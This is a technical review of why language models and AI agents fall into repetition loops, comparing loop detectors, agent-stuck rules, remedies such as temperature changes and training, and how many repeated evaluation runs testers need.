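| 0 | 100% | never leaves | – |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 20% |

Raising the temperature quickly gets the model out of the loop, but it doesn't help the model choose the right route. The trained model's accuracy at positive temperatures was about 20%. This can be worse for a user, because a program can detect a loop but not a finished wrong answer. To catch the error, the user would have to run the puzzle several times and notice that the routes lead to different places.

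When the training routes also included wrong turns followed by a return, the model could recover from a bad guess. It then solved 72% of the puzzles at temperature 1, but took 67 steps on average where a perfect learner would take 25. The OpenThinker3 models likewise rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. In the version with no hard step, the model at temperature 1 needed almost exactly as many steps as a perfect learner. A higher temperature therefore nearly fixes the problem when the learning errors are small, but when they are large it reduces looping and still leaves the output longer than necessary.

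Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, supports this view with newer models. The company's method finds the token at which a repetition begins and trains the model to prefer other plausible tokens at that point. On prompts chosen to be demanding, the rate of looping in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%. Before this training, a higher temperature improved the scores of the company's own model. Afterwards, both models scored best near temperature zero and worse near 1. Randomness had apparently helped by breaking loops, but otherwise made the reasoning slightly worse.

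A model can stop looping and still be stuck. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, applied the same training to Qwen3.5-4B and tested the model on 400 new prompts. Liquid AI's detector flagged 181 responses before training and none after. But the trained model's responses to 113 of those 181 prompts still ran to the token limit.

Another common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. It can damage text that needs repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues had a Gemma 4 model attempt one programming task 30 times with a strong penalty of 1.30, and 22 of the attempts ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. The penalty also changed the stock refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

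### Using a temperature sweep

Repeating a prompt at temperature zero is a poor test for loops. The student's five continuations of the letter problem all got stuck, so a program that takes the last word or number in each text as the answer could find perfect agreement. Resampling at temperature 1 makes most of the loops disappear, so the tester doesn't learn that the model fails at the lower temperature, which its users may have chosen to get repeatable results.

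A temperature sweep, which runs the same prompt at several temperatures, covers both cases. The tester records whether each response looped and what answer it gave:

| At low temperature | At higher temperatures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | One consistent answer | The model was stuck but can reach an answer |
| Loop | Several different answers | The model was stuck and is also guessing |
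| Loop | Loop | The model can't get past this point, or the correct answer itself repeats |
| An answer | The same answer | The answer is settled, though it may be wrong |

A temperature sweep distinguishes a loop from a settled answer, but it doesn't show that the settled answer is correct, because the last row includes self-consistent errors. Pipis and colleagues used their sweep to study the causes of looping and didn't test it as a check on single answers, so its error rates for that use are unknown.

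One run per temperature may be too few. On the letter problem, a useful insight appeared in 1 of the student's 50 continuations at temperature 0.7 and in 8 of 50 at temperature 1. At those rates, 20 samples would include at least one such continuation 33% of the time at 0.7 and 97% of the time at 1. Someone who tested only up to 0.7 could easily conclude that the model was unable to make progress.

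A temperature sweep is impossible on commercial models that don't let users set the temperature. One of these, Gemini 3.6 Flash, also returns an error if a request sets custom frequency or presence penalties, which discourage repetition, according to Google's documentation. For the Gemini 3 models that do accept a temperature, Google says the risk of looping at low settings is greatest in complex mathematics and reasoning.

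### Loops that survive a higher temperature

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a test called LoopBench from 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles with many speakers. They distinguish statement loops, in which sentences repeat, from numerical loops, in which digits repeat. They ran the open models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0. As they raised the temperature, they also widened the choice of tokens in other ways.

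Statement loops became less common as temperature rose, much as the earlier study would predict. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B they fell from 61% of responses to 45% and then 4%, and at temperature 1.0 none of the twelve reasoning models exceeded 9%. Raising the temperature was less effective against numerical loops. In Phi-4-reasoning they increased from 20% to 28% and then 39%.

Some of these numerical loops may be correct answers. The rule counts any repeating string of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop, on the grounds that no task needs more than 500 digits. But one of the published examples asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, the rule would count that answer as a loop.

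Separating the two kinds also helps with a disagreement about model size. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. These are the LoopBench rates at temperature 0.6:

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
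| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Within each family, larger models have fewer statement loops. In Qwen3, numerical loops increase by about as much, so the total stays nearly flat. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, at least on repeated sentences. The table also shows that size matters less than how a model was trained, since the smallest Qwen3 model has far fewer statement loops than the largest distilled one.

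The strongest commercial models in the test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both from 2025), looped on about 5% of the tasks when reasoning, almost always in digits.

Training choices can also make a small model loop less. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that the looping rate of a model with 1.2 billion parameters fell from 15.0% after training on worked examples to 4.3% after a stage that marked looping responses as the worse choice, and then to 0.4% after reinforcement learning that penalised repetition early on.

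### Loops of meaning

A model can get stuck in a loop without repeating itself word for word. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 4 model they tested to list the 88 constellations, it got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry. It looped in seven of eight runs at temperature 0.7. Because the numbering keeps changing, a search for exact repeats of 30 tokens would find nothing.

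Their own detector removes list numbers, then flags any response that has four identical lines in a row or ends with a passage of 5 to 40 tokens appearing at least three times in succession. When people checked 81 responses, 88% of those it had flagged were real loops, and it had found 82% of the loops. Across four Gemma 4 models, 46 of 256 responses still looped after the prompts were reworded.

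Larger Gemma 4 models sometimes generated thousands of tokens questioning a single fact, with remarks such as "Let me start over" worded differently each time. A complaint on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, describes a model that was given a bit-manipulation problem and checked its solution on 67,108,863, then on 67,108,864, and so on, without repeating a line, until it hit the token limit. The user estimated that this affected 3% to 5% of responses to logic and coding prompts.

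Reported looping rates therefore depend heavily on the detector. On the 400 Qwen3.5-4B prompts, Liquid AI's rule flagged 181 responses and the rule from Lazaridis and colleagues flagged 74. Only 95 of the 400 responses ended naturally, so at least 124 reached the token limit without being flagged by Liquid AI's rule. Some of these may have needed more tokens, and others may have repeated ideas in different words. Recording whether each run ended by itself will catch both, but will also raise some false alarms.

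Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the two kinds of loop as separate states in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*. In excessive reflection, the model keeps revisiting similar points and adds little, while in persistent looping it repeats identical text. They trained a classifier to distinguish these from useful reflection and direct answers, using where the model directs its attention as it writes. It scored 89.8% on average across five models. One of the classifier's three inputs is the length of the text so far, so some of its accuracy may come from stuck responses being long.

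Models often start repeating ideas before they repeat text. Duan and colleagues averaged a model's internal state over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of these averages. In the examples they show, the model began cycling through the same few groups while still wording each sentence differently.

They used this to build an early warning. A classifier gives sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher when the internal state resembles a loop. The program then keeps a running total:

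Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. A single odd sentence raises the total only briefly, but a steady drift keeps raising it. The method raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, it detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, with an average lead of at least 1,300 tokens. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal runs.

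About half of the runs in that test looped, which makes the alarm look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. For Phi-4-reasoning, the alarm caught 74% of loops early and wrongly flagged 28% of sound runs. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 runs were going to loop, it would catch 74 of them early and interrupt 252 sound runs. With more than three false alarms for every loop caught, the alarm is better used to start a second run than to stop the first. It also needs access to the model's internal states.

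Users who can read a model's reasoning but not its internals can look for patterns in the reasoning steps. *TRACES* (2026) labels each step by type and counts how often a model returns from constructing an answer to verifying it. On mathematics problems, every model tested did this more often in wrong solutions than in right ones. Hard problems probably need more checking and also produce more errors, so a high count may only mean that the problem is hard.

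## How to tell that an agent is stuck

An agent can be stuck even if its text never repeats, because it can describe each step in new words and still send the same request. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool for finding an unvisited server and another for marking a server as visited. It ran the same search three times and got the same server each time because it hadn't marked it as visited. Later in the run, it marked the server and moved on.

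One view is that a log is enough to diagnose a stuck agent, since a program can compare each call and result with earlier ones and raise an alarm when they repeat. The other is that a log shows repetition but not its cause, so a tester has to change something, such as the agent's history or feedback, and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Rules that look for repetition

Developers and researchers differ on when an agent counts as stuck. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, turns on its *agent stuck detector* by default. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government AI safety institutes ran together. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses repetition to decide when one model should hand over to another.

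| Source of the rule | The agent counts as stuck when | The rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | it repeats any earlier call and gets exactly the same result | repeats whose result includes a new time or ID |
| OpenHands | the same call gives the same result four times, or an error three times | an agent that rewords its thoughts, which the rule also compares |
| Seah and colleagues, calls | it makes three identical calls in a row | two calls that alternate |
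| Seah and colleagues, reasoning | two consecutive reasoning steps are more than 75% similar | the same failed plan in new words |
| Yu and colleagues | it chooses the same action in the same state for a third time | loops in which the recorded state keeps changing |

Suppose an agent tries to read a missing file, lists the folder, and keeps repeating these two steps. The rule from Chen and colleagues flags the third step. The rule from Yu and colleagues intervenes at the fifth, before the agent tries to read the file a third time. OpenHands has a separate rule for alternating calls, which needs six cycles, or twelve steps. The rule that looks for three identical calls in a row never flags this agent.

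Many systems count only consecutive repeated calls. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that reminds the agent after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical calls that fail in the same way. Any change in the arguments resets the count. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps fingerprints of the last 20 calls, so it can detect repeats even when other calls come between them. Its developers added this check after they saw agents repeatedly try to read a non-existent file, a problem that a limit on total steps was too coarse to catch.

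*TIDE* (2026) tracks the state of the environment instead of the agent's calls. An agent completes a cycle when it leaves a state and later returns to it. This may be sensible, for example when the agent returns to a junction to try another road. The agent is in a loop only if it then repeats the same cycle.

The choice of rule can change which model looks worse, and by how much. Seah and colleagues gave two openly released models, E and F, a set of cybersecurity puzzles:

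| Rule | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 28.9% of runs | 12.4% of runs |
| Reasoning more than 75% similar | 55.3% of runs | 3.6% of runs |

By subtraction, at least 26% of Model E's runs contained stagnant reasoning but not three identical calls in a row. At least 9% of Model F's runs contained three identical calls in a row but no stagnant reasoning. A tester who used only one of these rules would miss many runs that the other flags.

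### When a repeated call is the right one

An agent can have good reason to repeat a call, such as checking whether a slow job has finished or rerunning the same tests after each edit. Rules that compare only the calls would flag both. Chen and colleagues avoid many of these false alarms by also requiring the results to match. In their main test, 30% of the calls that Qwen3-8B repeated returned something new.

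An unchanged result can also be informative. If a test fails with the same error after an edit, the agent learns that the edit didn't fix the problem. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 60 runs in which a coding agent tried to repair real software. Error messages recurred within 36 of the 50 successful runs and 9 of the 10 failed ones. A run with a repeated error therefore had a 20% chance of failing, only slightly higher than the 17% for all runs. Stopping every run at its first repeated error would have ended 36 successful runs along with the nine failed ones.

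Li and colleagues therefore use repetition only to trigger a further check. When errors recur, or a run goes on much longer than earlier successful runs, an LLM judge assesses from a summary of recent actions whether the agent is still making progress. If the judge is confident that the agent is stuck, the program prompts the agent to try another approach. The program normally ends the run only if the same pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck.

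Repeats can be a less useful warning sign of failure when they are defined more loosely. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, such as calls to the same tool with a slightly different argument. With the full history available, the odds of failure in runs with near-duplicates were 0.68 times those in other runs, so near-duplicates were more common in successful runs. The odds ratio was 1.62 for exact loops and 2.00 for repeated calls that returned a new result, so new information doesn't guarantee progress.

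A rule that counts repeated calls also can't show whether the agent or its environment is at fault. In one run from the joint exercise, Model E said it was giving up because the system didn't respond, but it was unable to leave and wrote almost the same message on the next turn. In another task, the instructions named a file `encrypt.txt` when the real file was `encrypt.py`, and this mistake made four of ten attempts fail. A person can find such faults by reading the log.

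### Endless loops from missing limits

Some loops never end because of the program that runs the model. A planner might ask a model for a plan, fail to parse the reply and ask again, with no limit on attempts. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops like this. Its tool reported 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

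That is less than 1% of the projects, though the tool may have missed others. A limit helps only if it covers the loop in question. A cap of ten turns on each agent call won't stop an outer loop that keeps starting new calls.

Developers can find these faults before anyone runs the agent, whereas repetition rules and changed conditions both require running it. But a limit only reduces how many calls a stuck agent wastes. An agent that makes 50 useless calls and then stops at its limit is still stuck, and Hou and colleagues exclude cases where the only sign of trouble is a lack of progress.

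### Changing what the agent remembers

The second view treats a stuck agent as something to experiment on. In the joint exercise, for example, doubling Model E's allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly changed its success rate. Lack of tokens was therefore not the main problem, even though the model had used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed runs on the harder set of puzzles.

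Chen and colleagues changed the agent's history. Long runs often exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so many systems use context compression, which replaces the earlier history with a shorter summary. In this study, the program kept the task and the six most recent messages, and the model itself summarised everything in between. Qwen3-8B attempted 300 tasks from CodeGym, a set of programming problems that the agent solves through tool calls. The share of runs with at least one loop rose as compression began earlier:

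| History | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
| Full | 29.0% |
| Summarised above 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| Summarised above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| Summarised above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |

To find out why, they took 300 compressed histories, each ending just before the agent chose its next action, and made two versions of each, one with the record of the last completed call and its result and one without it. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the completed call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the missing record caused the difference.

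The wording of the record mattered much less than whether there was one. In a similar test at 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call 15% of the time with the original record and 43% with no record. The rate was 18% with a one-line note of the call and its result, and 19% with only the returned value.

Agents also loop when their earlier calls are still in context. In 25.2% of the compressed runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call that its context still contained word for word, close to the 29.0% of runs in which it looped with the full history. In another 32.1% of the compressed runs, it repeated only calls that the summary had replaced. Compression thus seems to add loops by removing records of earlier calls, on top of the agent's existing tendency to loop.

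Even with better summaries that explicitly listed past actions, 52% to 63% of runs still looped. This can be consistent with the test on single decisions because small risks add up over a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of a useless repeat at each of 15 independent steps, about 40% of its runs would contain at least one.

The effect of compressing an agent's history varies between models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chen and colleagues report a 2.9-fold increase in the loop rate, but they compare all the full-history runs with only the compressed runs that were long enough to need a summary, and longer runs have more chances to loop. Over all 300 tasks, the rate rose 1.6-fold, from 21.3% to 34.3%. Llama-3.1-8B looped about as often with compression (43.7% of runs) as with its full history (44.0%).

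These experiments revealed a cause that no repetition rule could have identified, because a loop looks the same in the log whether the agent lacked the earlier result or ignored it. But they required rebuilding the agent's context at each point and sampling from it many times, so they suit a developer trying to fix an agent better than a user deciding whether to stop a run.

### Giving the agent false feedback

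*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) changed the feedback instead. Its task is the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four joints, where the positions of some joints determine whether others can move. The agent has to work out these dependencies by trial and error. In a simulation, GPT-4o chose one joint at a time and received a report of what had happened. The researchers left the puzzle unchanged but inverted the report with a fixed probability, so that a joint that had moved was reported as not having moved, or the reverse.

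With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded about 2.85 times as often, in roughly 66% of trials, and its success rate fell again when more of them were false. Reports that were false half the time would have been as useful as coin tosses, so at 40% they carried very little information, and the agent is very unlikely to have succeeded by understanding the puzzle better.

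Zenkri and Brock suggest that the false reports broke up loops. When a joint won't move, an accurate report leaves the agent in the same state, and it tends to repeat itself. A false report changes the text the model sees. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions appeared at least twice in a trial. Loops occurred in about 80% of trials with accurate reports, and the rate was about 26% lower at the best noise level.

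These results are uncertain, partly because each noise level had only 30 trials, so 23.3% is seven successes. A rough 95% interval for the success rate is 12% to 41% with accurate reports and 49% to 81% at the 40% noise level. The gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but choosing the best of six noise levels after seeing the results probably exaggerates it. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Zenkri and Brock say the result may not hold for newer ones.

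The link between loops and success is weaker still, because it is only a correlation (−0.69), and success could reduce the number of loops. A trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so successful trials are shorter and give a sequence fewer chances to recur. This is a serious problem with this definition of a loop, because an agent picking among four joints at random would repeat a sequence of three actions in about three-quarters of 20-action trials but in less than a fifth of 10-action trials. Comparing only the first few actions of every trial would have avoided this.

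The same study provides some further support from tests of OpenAI's o1 on a real robot. The model misread about 22% of the outcomes when given camera images and 5% when given the exact state as text. It solved 80% of trials either way, but took up to 11 steps to reach that level with images and 15 with text. Each condition had only ten trials.

### What a loop predicts

Runs with loops fail more often. Chen and colleagues compared them with other runs of the same model, all with compression:

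| Model | Failure with a loop | Failure without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs were about four times as likely to fail. Just over half of them still succeeded, so a loop justifies checking a run but not discarding it.

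The table doesn't show that loops cause failures. A hard task takes more steps, which gives the agent more opportunities to repeat itself, and is also more likely to end in failure. With Qwen3-8B, 4% of the first five steps were looping actions, compared with 43% of steps 16 to 20. An agent that doesn't know how to solve a task may also repeat actions because it has nothing better to try.

One way to test for cause is to remove the loops and see whether success rises. If looping accounted for the whole gap in failure rates, then

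expected gain = reduction in loop rate × gap in failure rate

Chen and colleagues trained models to avoid loops, using a method described below. For Qwen3-8B, the loop rate fell by 51.2 points and the gap is 17.2 points. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain in success of 8.8 points, but success rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 7.1 points, and success rose by 7.2.

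The result for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, fits the idea that loops prevented it from finishing tasks it could otherwise have solved. The smaller model apparently couldn't solve most of its looping tasks even without the loops. The Qwen3-14B result isn't proof, though, because training can improve an agent in other ways. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on examples from other kinds of task, its success rate on CodeGym rose from 25.1% to 31.3% in a single evaluation, while its loop rate hardly changed.

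### Blocking, reminding and handing over

The simplest remedy is to block a duplicate call and return the earlier result with a warning. The table compares blocking with other remedies for Qwen3-8B under compression. The loop rate for blocking counts only calls that the program executed.

| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Block duplicate calls | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
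| Remind the agent when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when it is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Raise the temperature to 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Train on its own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Blocking repeated calls removed nearly all the executed loops without making the agent more successful. In 71% of tasks, about as often as before, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, and each proposal used up a step. A developer who measured only executed calls would think the problem had gone away.

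A higher temperature increased the loop rate here, although it usually reduces loops in reasoning text. The success rate rose too, but that figure comes from one run of 300 tasks, with a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the gain could be chance. In the joint exercise, raising Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 more than doubled the number of distinct tool calls it made but lowered its scores by 39%.

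Reminders can work when the agent has nothing left to do. In *RADAgent* (2026), which uses open models to run a DNA-sequencing pipeline, the model tended to repeat a call because it failed to detect that the task was complete. A reminder to write its summary stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases, though these came from only six sessions. The CodeGym agent more often had work left, and a reminder doesn't supply the missing step.

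A stronger model may be able to get a stuck agent moving again. Yu and colleagues tested this with Jev, a fast model that picks an action from a list without writing out any reasoning. If Jev chooses the same action in the same state for a third time, their method, LoopRoute, discards the choice and lets a language model take the next two actions before Jev resumes. In one household task, Jev was supposed to cool a tomato before putting it in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. The language model took the tomato out, and Jev went on to finish the task.

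In MapReader, a text game about finding and fetching objects, Jev alone solved 39 of 100 games. It repeated itself in 64 games and solved only three of those. When the program blocked the repeated action and took Jev's next choice instead, Jev solved 62. With help from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 97, even though this version allowed more repeated actions than blocking did (282 against 42). Blocking recovered some of the lost games, but most of the gain came from DeepSeek's choice of next actions.

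The timing of the help also seems to matter. With another language model, GLM-5.3, Jev solved 99 games when loops triggered the handover and 74 when handovers happened at random, although the language model took about the same number of actions in both cases. The comparison isn't exact, because each random handover lasted one action instead of two. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* has a similar option that gives a stronger model one turn when the agent is stuck. Developers can also exempt tools that are harmless to call repeatedly.

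Rules that detect repetition can't prevent irreversible mistakes that an agent makes before it starts to loop. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 cooking games in a set when it chose every action, but only 83 when it helped the agent Jev only after Jev got into a loop. In all 17 failures, Jev had already taken an action it couldn't undo, such as ruining an ingredient.

### Training an agent on its own loops

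Chen and colleagues' remedy, DeLoop, uses the repetition rule to produce training data. When an agent repeats a call, the program records that action as the worse choice. If the agent later breaks out of the loop, the program records the first action that does so as the better choice for the same point in the history. In the server example, the repeated search is the worse choice and marking the server is the better one. The method needs no answer key, and 83% of the training pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

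The full method, which trains on both actions in each pair, left Qwen3-8B looping in 6.1% of runs, compared with 37.7% when the model was trained only to imitate the better action. The trained model was still more likely to repeat a call when a retry was reasonable. It did so 36% of the time at points where a repeated call had earlier returned something new, compared with 8% at points where it had looped.

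A low loop rate can also mean that the agent does very little. Part of the improvement comes from stopping sooner. At points where the original model had looped, the trained one submitted a final answer 24% of the time, up from 4%. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average, while the original took 13 steps and solved the same share, 30.1%. But a version trained with a higher learning rate, which looped in only 0.7% of runs, averaged just 1.6 steps per task, and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

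## How many runs to make, and which kind

Extra runs cost money and take time. How many to make and what to change between them depend on how the failure occurs and what the tester wants to learn. Two more runs may be enough to check one answer, while finding a rare failure can take more than a hundred.

### The chance of catching a failure

Suppose a failure strikes each run independently with probability p. All n runs miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one run shows it is

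1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.05, ten runs show the failure with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. Raising that to 0.95 takes 59 runs.

Now suppose that the failure depends on the wording, occurring every time with a tenth of wordings and never with the rest. Ten repeats of one randomly chosen wording have a 0.10 probability of showing the failure. Ten different wordings have a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

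If the failure strikes on every wording, a single run shows it to a tester who has an answer key. A tester without a key has to rely on disagreement between runs, and these self-consistent errors produce none. The table gives both probabilities for each case:

| The failure strikes | Ten repeats: it appears | Ten repeats: runs disagree | Ten wordings: it appears | Ten wordings: runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
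| 5% of runs, whatever the wording | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| every run on a tenth of wordings | 10% | 0% | 65% | 65% |
| every run on every wording | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Most real failures probably lie between the first two rows, with some wordings riskier than others. Suppose half of all wordings never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time. Ten runs with different wordings will show at least one failure 65% of the time, compared with 45% for ten runs of one randomly chosen wording. Different wordings are always at least as likely as repeats to show a failure in this calculation, because the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over wordings is at least as large as (1 − average p)ⁿ, where p is a wording's failure rate and n is the number of runs. This assumes that the tester draws wordings at random from those users will send, and that every rewording is sound.

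### False alarms

The second assumption often fails. If each rewording has a 2% chance of changing the question's meaning, a set of ten has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of including at least one faulty version. A tester could ignore a single odd answer and act only when at least two of the ten differ from the rest. The chance of two or more faulty versions is only 1.6%, but this rule also lowers the chance of catching the failure that occurs on a tenth of wordings from 65% to 26%.

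Repeats also raise false alarms, because a model that usually answers correctly will sometimes slip. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions, that each run is wrong 5% of the time, and that its wrong runs on any one question all give the same wrong answer. The first run produces about 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. The user then repeats each question and applies one of three rules:

| Rule for flagging the first answer | Wrong answers flagged, of 50 | Right answers flagged, of 950 |
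|---|---|---|
| One more run, and it differs | 48 | 48 |
| Two more runs, and both differ | 45 | 2 |
| Ten more runs, and any of them differs | 50 | 381 |

Extra runs make the check worse if the user treats any disagreement as a warning. If the model's first answer is wrong, the next run will probably contradict it, so two more runs are enough to check an answer. Ten or more runs are useful for finding out in advance whether a model can fail on a prompt.

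The two-run rule works only if the model usually gets the question right. If the wording may have caused the error, the two extra runs should use new wordings.

### Searching for rare failures

Safety testers often need to know which prompts can ever produce a harmful reply. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, and for several models a large majority of prompts showed no failures. But three runs without a failure are weak evidence that a given prompt never fails. If the runs are independent, a prompt that fails 63% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all three.

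Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much a small number of runs can miss. They sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test, to two small open models, first five times each and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times each:

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
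| Unsafe replies, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Making thirty times as many runs hardly changed the average but at least doubled the number of prompts known to fail. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 95% chance in 150.

Long searches also give the LLM judge that labelled the replies more chances to make a mistake. The judge agreed with a person on 80% of a sample of 200 replies. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, it would mark 14% of prompts that only ever get safe replies as failures after 150 runs. The Gemma result makes this less worrying, since only 3.8% of the prompts that had passed five runs failed in the longer test. Mistakes could still cluster on certain prompts, so a person should read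 at least some of the replies behind these new failures.

Running every prompt 150 times took about 854,000 replies per model. To reduce that number, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the five-run test and on features of each prompt's text, then used it to rank the prompts that had shown no failure by risk. For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts ranked riskiest failed in the longer test, compared with about 79 expected from a random choice of the same size. Choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed did nearly as well for Qwen, so a tester may not need to train a classifier.

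*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) also divides runs unevenly, but to estimate each reply's average score. Its method gives more repeated judge calls to the replies whose scores vary most. This would be a poor way to search for hidden failures, because a prompt that has passed five times shows no variation, so it would get few further runs.

Estimating a prompt's failure rate takes even more runs than showing that it can fail. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data science prompt about 100 times. With 100 runs, the 95% margin of error on a rate near 50% is still about 10 percentage points. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends adding runs until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out, rather than using a fixed number.

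### Dividing a budget over a test set

The best plan changes again when the aim is a model's average score. Suppose N questions each appear in V wordings, with R runs of each. The variance of the average is then

q/N + w/V + c/(NV) + r/(NVR)

Here q measures how much questions differ in difficulty, w how much wordings differ in their average score, c how much the effect of a wording varies from question to question, and r how much scores vary between repeats. Adding questions shrinks the terms for q, c and r, while adding repeats shrinks only the term for r.

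Take a model that answers about 78% of questions correctly, with q = 0.10, w = 0.001, c = 0.02 and r = 0.05. These are invented figures, but they add up to the right total for that accuracy. The table compares four ways of spending 600 calls:

| Plan | Standard error of the score | Answers to compare per question |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one wording, three repeats | 4.1 points | 3 |
| 600 questions, one wording, one run | 3.6 points | none |
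| 200 questions, three wordings, one run each | 3.1 points | 3 |
| 600 questions, ten wordings shared out among them, one run | 2.0 points | none |

For a fixed number of runs, asking each question once gives the most precise estimate of a model's average score. Errors on single questions average out over a large test, and a new question adds more information than a repeat of an old one. But a single answer per question can't show which questions the model answers inconsistently. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs repeated runs of that question, since runs on other questions won't help.

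The value of q depends on what the score is meant to describe. In its *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The formula's first term matters only for the second kind of accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also treats the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population.

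### What the variance looks like in practice

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates these components for 200 MMLU questions, using four prompts, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and differences between prompts for 2.7%. Another version of the paper gives 43.4% and 0.5%, which lead to the same order of priorities.

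Messing then used the estimates to plan how to spend a fixed number of calls, and tested the plan in 1,000 simulations. The plan adds questions until it has used them all, then adds prompts. Repeating each call three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the plan's error. Much of this difference arises because three repeats leave enough calls for only a third as many questions. If questions cause nearly all the variance, that multiplies the error by √3, or about 1.7. Once every question has been used, more repeats of one prompt can't remove the error that comes from having chosen that prompt.

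The prompt-related share depends heavily on which prompts the tester includes. Messing wrote a fifth prompt but excluded it. It lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%, and a tester who had not read them could have concluded that MMLU scores depend mostly on wording.

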